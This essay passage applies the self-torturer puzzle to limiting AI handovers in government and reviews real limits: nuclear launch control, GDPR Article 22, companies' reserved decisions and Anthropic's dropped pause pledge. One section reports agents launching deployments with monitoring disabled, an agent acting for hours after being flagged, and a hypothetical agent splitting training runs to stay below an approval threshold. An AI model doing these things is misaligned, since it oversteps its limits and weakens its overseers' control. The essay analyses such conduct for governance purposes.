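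Suppose the man takes the money when two settings are no more than 300 apart and chooses less pain when they are further apart. He then prefers 300 to every lower setting. He also prefers 301 to 300, but he prefers 0 to 301, so Carlson's test picks out exactly 300. Real preferences are hazier, so Carlson suggests comparing settings spaced far enough apart for the man's preferences to be clear, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. If he clearly prefers 300 to every lower setting on that list, and clearly prefers one of those lower settings to 350, he should plan to stop at 300. A spacing of 70 could point to 280 instead. Carlson prefers the finest spacing that works, but it may be vague which spacing that is.

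White's rule looks like the sunk-cost fallacy, because it tells the man to consider settings to which he can't return. White defends it with the example of a promise to bring home milk. If the nearest shop closes early, the inconvenience of going elsewhere excuses you from keeping the promise. If it closes while you are in the pub with friends, you should walk to the late-night market, because you have to justify going to the pub and then coming home without milk. Similarly, a man who moves from 399 to 400 has to justify going from 0 to 400, since he knew from the beginning where the steps would lead.

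Portmore objects that White would allow a man who has resolved to stop at 50 to go on to 51 if some other reasonable plan included that step. He also thinks White hasn't explained why a plan nobody made should matter to someone whose only aim is to satisfy his preferences. The milk example helps with a moral duty to another person, but it is less clear that the man owes his earlier self a justification. White's rule is also less helpful to someone who has passed every reasonable stopping point. White isn't sure whether planning to reach 999 would have been any worse than planning to reach 998, but he allows that the rule might apply again from a later starting point.

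### When the better option isn't the right one

Portmore accepts that advancing would always satisfy the self-torturer's preferences better than stopping. He denies that the self-torturer therefore always ought to advance, because sometimes a person can do what is best only by reasoning badly. For example, someone who concludes from a correlation alone that vitamins lengthen life has reasoned badly, even if the belief is true and does her good. Portmore thinks it can't be true that she ought to form the belief that way.

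Portmore imagines a man called Faizal who has resolved to stop at 50. Faizal might reach 51 by accidentally knocking the dial, but that wouldn't be a choice. To go there on purpose, he would have to give in to the temptation to continue, which he made the resolution to resist. Following the philosopher Richard Holton, Portmore counts this as a bad response to Faizal's reasons. So going to 51 would satisfy Faizal's preferences better, but it isn't what he ought to do.

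Faizal didn't need an exact plan before his first turn. Portmore requires a resolution only when going on without one would risk passing every reasonable stopping point. The man without a plan who ended at 1,000 went wrong by continuing without a resolution once he needed one, while the one who stopped at 300 may have done nothing wrong.

The weak point is how much an arbitrary resolution can justify. Faizal could just as well have resolved to stop at 51, and then giving in to the same temptation at 50 would have been harmless. If he goes to 51 and stays there, it is hard to say what he has lost. His resolution matters more if he can't rely on himself to stay at 51.

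### If 300, why not 301?

Even a man who accepts all this advice has to name a setting. Suppose that 300 is a reasonable place to stop. He can't feel the difference at 301 and would be $10,000 richer there, so 301 seems reasonable too. The same argument then leads to 302, and eventually to 1,000. This is the sorites paradox with "reasonable stopping point" in place of "heap". For some setting, it is false that if that setting is reasonable, the next one is too, but knowing this doesn't tell the man where to stop.

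People make arbitrary choices of this kind every day. Elson compares the man to Buridan's ass, the hypothetical donkey that starves between two equally good meals because it has no reason to prefer either, and says he should "simply pick" a setting in the vague zone. MacIntosh suggests using a coin or a random number generator to choose a setting within a safe range. Tenenbaum and Raffman don't think any method is necessary. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web could always browse for one more second, but usually stops in time without calculating when. The man has a good reason to stop somewhere, even though he has no special reason to prefer 300 to 301.

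Choosing the wrong one of two neighbouring settings also makes very little difference to him. The choice between 300 and 400 matters more, because it involves $1 million and a hundred small increases in pain. So it is worth comparing distant settings, as Carlson proposes, to narrow the range before picking one.

Once the man has picked 300 as his stopping point, he can no longer treat it as just another setting, because whatever persuades him to go to 301 will be just as persuasive when he gets there. If he is 99 per cent likely to take another step after each extra one, going one further means taking about 100 more steps on average, with a 37 per cent chance of taking more than 100. If he is 50 per cent likely, it means taking two on average. Bratman's warning about the slope is best understood as an estimate of this probability, which differs from person to person. Someone who really can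 go one further and stop gives up $10,000 with no benefit by refusing, but his confidence that he will stop next time is not enough evidence that he can.

He can also leave a margin. If the pain might become unacceptable at around 400, stopping at 300 means that a slip or two won't be a disaster. The exact number is still arbitrary, since a margin of 90 or 110 would do as well, but he has a good reason not to choose 399. He also has a reason to choose the low end of any range, because Quinn's device lets him turn the dial up later but never down. Stopping too early only delays him, whereas stopping too late leaves him in pain for the rest of his life.

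### A cap on handovers

The agency might similarly limit itself to 300 of its 1,000 handovers and refuse the 301st. The refusal will look bad, because some claimants will wait longer for a decision and nobody will be able to identify the control it preserved. The University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) describes the same problem in national climate policy. A small rise in British aviation tax might close a regional airport and put people out of work, while making a negligible difference to the climate. Judging each policy separately would be a mistake, but agreeing on a goal is easier than keeping to it when each step visibly harms someone.

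The agency is also less certain about the future than the self-torturer, who can try out every setting in advance. Quinn and White both allow someone to drop a plan when something unforeseen happens, and AI systems change quickly. This exception could easily undo the cap, since there will always be a newer system. But if the agency expected better systems when it chose 300, their arrival doesn't count as unforeseen, just as the self-torturer's wish to continue doesn't.

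Suppose the agency set the cap expecting errors in benefit decisions to fall from 5 per cent to 3. If they fall to 3, it has no new reason to raise the cap, but if they fall to 0.1, it may have one. The agency should then work out a new cap by comparing states far apart, as it did the first time, because asking only whether to allow one more handover would bring back the original problem. It would help to write down at the start which results would be a reason to reconsider the cap.

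### People who didn't choose the cap

The self-torturer remembers choosing 300 and why, but the officials who chose the agency's cap may have left by the time the agency reaches it. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a self-torturer who doesn't remember his earlier turns, thinks his pain comes from an accident, and has no reason to expect further offers. Each of his decisions seems rational even if he ends in agony. Similarly, in an agency with high staff turnover and poor records, each new team might think the existing level of automation was normal and consider the next proposal on its own.

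Even careful officials could go too far if each compared further handovers only with the state she inherited. Suppose that every minister has the preferences in Carlson's example, and so will accept up to 300 handovers from her starting point. The first minister goes from state 0 to state 300 and stops. The second starts counting at 300 and stops at 600, the third stops at 900, and the fourth reaches 1,000. Each has followed Carlson's test during her own term, although all four would prefer state 0 to state 301.

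White's rule would prevent this only if the agency itself has to answer for the whole series of choices from state 0. He writes about individuals, and holds them responsible because they knew or should have known at the outset where their choices would lead. A later minister wasn't there at the outset, so it seems fair to hold her responsible for the whole series only if the agency has records showing her how it worked in state 0 and what her predecessors expected.

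Portmore's argument doesn't transfer well either. A new minister never resolved to stop at 300, so she can raise the cap without breaking a resolution of her own. Tenenbaum and Raffman's account would permit her to stop, but it would permit her successors to stop too. If each of twenty successive ministers has a 5 per cent chance of stopping, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them does. A single person who goes too far is at least the one who failed, but the ministers would have failed together, and each could say that she expected a later one to stop.

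A new minister has a reason of her own to respect an inherited cap, because moving it once would make it easier to move again. So if she wants any cap to last, she should keep the old one unless she has evidence that would have persuaded the people who set it to choose differently. This reason doesn't apply to a minister who wants no cap, and it isn't a good reason to keep a cap that was a mistake from the beginning. Unlike the self-torturer, who binds only himself, the first minister binds people who had no say in the decision.

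Requiring a large majority to raise the cap would help if the deciding body's members disagree. It would do nothing if they all have the self-torturer's preferences, because every one of them would vote for 301 over 300. The body could instead require anyone who wants to raise the cap to propose a new final number and compare it with state 0 and several states in between. With the preferences in the example, every member would then vote against 301, because they would all rather be in state 0.

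## Limits already drawn: nuclear launch, automated decisions in EU law and AI companies' own rules

The agency's cap of 300 handovers is invented, but governments and companies have already promised to keep some real decisions in human hands. They chose a kind of decision that machines wouldn't make alone, or a level of AI capability that machines wouldn't go past alone. None of them capped the number of handovers.

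### Launching nuclear weapons

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point.

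The two leaders had good reason to choose this decision, since nobody can take back a launch. They also avoid having to explain why the line is at 300 and not 301, because launching a nuclear weapon isn't much like any neighbouring decision.

The difficulty is in the steps before a launch. Suppose an AI system filters radar and satellite signals, estimates the chance that an attack is under way, ranks the possible responses and drafts the order, which a president then approves. The statement doesn't rule out any of these steps, and the president still decides to use the weapons. But like the board whose AI system chose the shortlist, the president may be approving something the system has largely settled.

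Requiring a human to approve a nuclear launch might add little protection. Suppose a real attack begins on 1 day in 100,000 and the warning system always detects it, but also raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Ten out of every eleven alarms are then false. A president who treats every alarm as proof will usually launch by mistake, even though a human made each decision. Human control helps only if the president has other evidence. If a second, independent system wrongly confirms only one false alarm in a thousand, about 99 per cent of the alarms it confirms are real. If the same AI model processes the signals for both systems, one error could produce both alarms, and the second would be much weaker evidence.

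The statement also doesn't define "human control" or provide a way to check it. An outsider can't easily tell a president who weighs the evidence from one who approves whatever appears on the screen. The statement was a sentence in a meeting summary, not a treaty, so it put no legal duty on Xi's successor or on Biden's, and Biden left office two months later. Agreeing to it was probably easy for both leaders, because neither had an obvious wish to hand this decision over. It is therefore weak evidence that governments would keep to a limit that required them to give something up.

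### A credit score that settles a loan

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The law allows such decisions in some circumstances, for example when a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents. In those two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

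Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The word looks exact, and it seems to exclude any decision in which a person takes part. A company could then easily evade the article by paying a clerk to click "approve". Two companies could also divide the decision so that neither seems to make it alone.

A German case involved a division of that kind. SCHUFA, a credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet future payments and passes this score to lenders. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it made no decision itself because the lender decided independently. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Bristows'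 *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

Verfassungsblog (2023) gives two reasons for the ruling. First, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Second, people have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision under Article 22, and this protection would have had a gap if the score didn't count as a decision. The agency that knew the logic wouldn't have had to explain it, and the bank that refused the loan might not have been able to.

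Each company could have used a version of the torturers' excuse, the agency by saying it only produced a number and the bank by saying it only followed one. The court considered their actions together and treated producing the number as the decision when that number determined the result.

When the court closed the loophole, it gave up the apparent exactness of "solely". A bank that refuses everyone with a low score draws strongly on it and a bank that ignores the score doesn't, but one can imagine a long series of banks between them, each relying on the score slightly less than the last. The agency's position also depends on its customers, because the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does.

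A bank's refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the score is deciding its refusals. Suppose two banks each refuse 95 out of 100 applicants with low scores. Staff at one look only at the score, while staff at the other study each applicant's income and debts and usually reach the same conclusion. To tell the banks apart, a regulator could have them hide the score from staff in a random half of the files. If the first bank's staff then refused only 40 out of 100 low-scoring applicants whose scores were hidden, and the second's refused 93, the score would be deciding most refusals at the first bank and hardly any at the second. The same kind of comparison showed the agents' influence on the 61 analysts.

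Article 22 applies to one decision at a time, so a country could automate thousands of kinds of decision under its exceptions without breaking it. When decisions are handed over step by step, the right to contest them may matter more than the prohibition. Residents of the town with a thousand organisations lost the power to get mistakes put right, and a law that preserved this power at every step would prevent that loss even if all thousand organisations automated.

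### Decisions that AI companies might reserve

An AI company could list the decisions it will never hand to its own systems. These are reserved decisions, and Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish them. They have in mind decisions to go ahead or stop whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong. Their candidates include:

- approving a costly training run or scaling up experiments
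- releasing a model, inside or outside the company
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- choosing which version of a model to develop further
- pausing development on safety grounds, and retiring or replacing models.

They report that it is still unclear which of these the companies will keep. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't named them. Epoch AI's list of research tasks is no substitute because it leaves out safety decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

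A published list would be easier to check than a promise to stay in control, though some of its items are matters of degree. Suppose a company requires human approval for any training run that costs more than $10 million. An agent planning $36 million of training could divide it into four runs of $9 million without needing approval. It might do this only because shorter runs are more convenient, not to escape supervision. The company could prevent this by also limiting what agents may spend across all runs, say to $20 million a month. The third run in a month would then take the total to $27 million, so a person would have to approve it.

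Agents have already come close to some of these decisions. Pistillo and colleagues, whose list includes weakening oversight, report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Without a published list from OpenAI, outsiders can't say whether the agents took a decision that the company had meant to keep.

Reserving a decision for people also doesn't guarantee that they can make it in time. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. People had the authority to stop the run throughout, but the agent could go on acting for nearly three hours.

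Planting flawed proposals, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest, would help to show whether people really judge what they approve. But people probably catch more flaws when they suspect a test, so a good result may overstate how well they usually check. The test is also less informative for rare decisions. A company that makes 20 reserved decisions a year could hardly plant more than five flawed proposals without putting everyone on guard, and managers who miss 45 per cent of flawed proposals would still catch all five about one time in twenty. The test is much more informative for code changes, where a company can plant a thousand flawed proposals.

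### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic set itself a limit that could have become very expensive, publishing a Responsible Scaling Policy that required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The 2023 text said that the policy implicitly required a temporary pause in training if safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

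The company dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says Anthropic cannot commit to the recommendations alone. The main reason it gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

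In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.
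- **Cost.** Some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company. The post cites RAND's finding that the highest standard of security against theft is "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that it had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund mention this argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

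The new policy still promises delay in two cases. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will also delay if it needs to catch up on safety and has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation the company was worried about. A later revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but does not commit it to doing so.

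Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think the change broke Anthropic's commitments, and that some now regard all such pledges by AI companies as worthless. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody will keep. They also point out that a footnote to the old pledge contained an escape clause. The first version let the company loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival, and the second widened this to any rival that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

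The old pledge was also conditional, but the starting point has changed. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if other companies didn't match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards for future models and will strengthen them if others do. Suppose two companies each promise to be as careful as the other. If both start strict, each has a reason to stay strict, but if both start lax, each can keep its promise by staying lax, and neither has to move first.

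### Was this a plan abandoned under pressure?

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member contrasted the new policy's flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. His plan worked because he couldn't untie himself, but Anthropic could always rewrite its own policy.

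Quinn advised the self-torturer to keep to a reasonable plan unless something unforeseen happened. Anthropic's reasons only partly meet that test. It had foreseen careless rivals, which is why it wrote the escape clause. It had hoped that governments would act by the time its models became dangerous, but their failure to do so wasn't much of a surprise. Anthropic says the ambiguity of the tests did surprise it. But uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a reason for a wider margin, and the old policy already provided one by treating a model as over the threshold unless Anthropic could show that it was below.

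The remaining justification for dropping the pledge is the collective action problem, and that argument could be correct. Suppose the industry creates a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and one company's pause would remove 2 percentage points of it, but rivals who take over its customers would put back 1. If the company's safety research would have lowered the risk by 1.5 points, pausing raises the total to 10.5 per cent; if by only half a point, pausing lowers it to 9.5 per cent. Nobody has reliable figures for such a calculation, and the company that has to estimate them earns more if it concludes that it should continue.

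Anthropic put the safeguards for its third safety level into effect in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. It rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where it expected the cost to be prohibitive. The company resembles a self-torturer who resolves to stop at 300 and replaces the resolution at 250. He hasn't passed his limit, and nobody can know whether he would have. One company's history can't establish a general rule, but it fits the suspicion that organisations keep to voluntary limits while the cost is low.

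Anthropic has also changed its threshold for automated research. In 2025 one trigger was a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 3.0 changed this to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and the company revised the test again in April and July 2026. The July version is met if progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. It is also met if AI can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

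Suppose progress without AI would have fallen to 40 per cent of its old rate, because money and new ideas were running out, and AI restored the old rate. AI would have made progress 2.5 times as fast as it would have been without it, but the company still wouldn't have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture runaway acceleration, and a steady overall rate gives no strong reason to expect that. This is a fair argument about runaway acceleration, but people could lose their understanding of the research just as quickly, since AI would be doing most of it whether or not overall progress sped up. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

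### Exact limits or standards

Many people who want to keep AI under control ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. This is a standard that somebody has to interpret in each case. A bright line, by contrast, is an exact limit that people adopt because it is easy to check, even if its position is somewhat arbitrary.

Suppose the agency requires officials to spend at least ten minutes on every benefit claim that the AI system recommends refusing. An inspector can check this in the computer's log. But of 1,000 refusals, 800 might be simple cases that need two minutes and 200 might be complicated ones that need an hour. Officials who gave each claim only the minimum would spend 8,000 of their 10,000 minutes on the simple cases, and each complicated one would get a sixth of the time it needs. An official could also open a file, leave it for ten minutes,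 and approve the refusal without reading it.

Under the standard, the inspector could ask whether the official understood the case, so the coffee wouldn't help and the hour could be spent where it was needed. The drawback is that inspectors would disagree about a one-minute review of a simple claim, though everybody would call ten seconds too short and an hour long enough. A manager under pressure could keep shortening reviews by one second, asking each time how a single second could make control meaningless. Under the exact rule, a review of nine minutes and 59 seconds is a breach, even if it feels silly to call it one.

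The agency could use both, with a short minimum review time for every case and an inspector who judges a random sample of complicated ones. The minimum would stop review time from gradually shrinking to nothing, and the inspector would catch officials who let the time pass without reviewing the case.

Whether a limit lasts seems to depend less on how exact it is than on who can change it. The word "solely" in the EU rule on automated decisions was close to a bright line, and the court strengthened the protection by turning it into a standard. Anthropic replaced its own detailed lists of future safeguards with a demand for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and its critics think this weakened the protection. The company itself concedes that developers may differ greatly about what counts as a good argument.

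| Limit | Who can check it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Nobody outside the two governments | Either government |
| Article 22 | Regulators and courts | EU legislators, and courts by interpretation |
| Reserved decisions, as proposed | Government or independent assessors | The company, unless a law fixes the list |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Outside reviewers, in some circumstances | Anthropic's board, in consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust |

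SCHUFA could not rewrite Article 22, but Anthropic could rewrite its own pledge, and the company's rules require it only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. An AI company could make its limits harder to drop by promising a year's notice before loosening any of them, while remaining free to tighten them at once. Had Anthropic made that promise, its old pledge would still apply until February 2027. It could abandon the notice period too, but it would have to do so publicly and before it knew exactly which model the pledge would delay.
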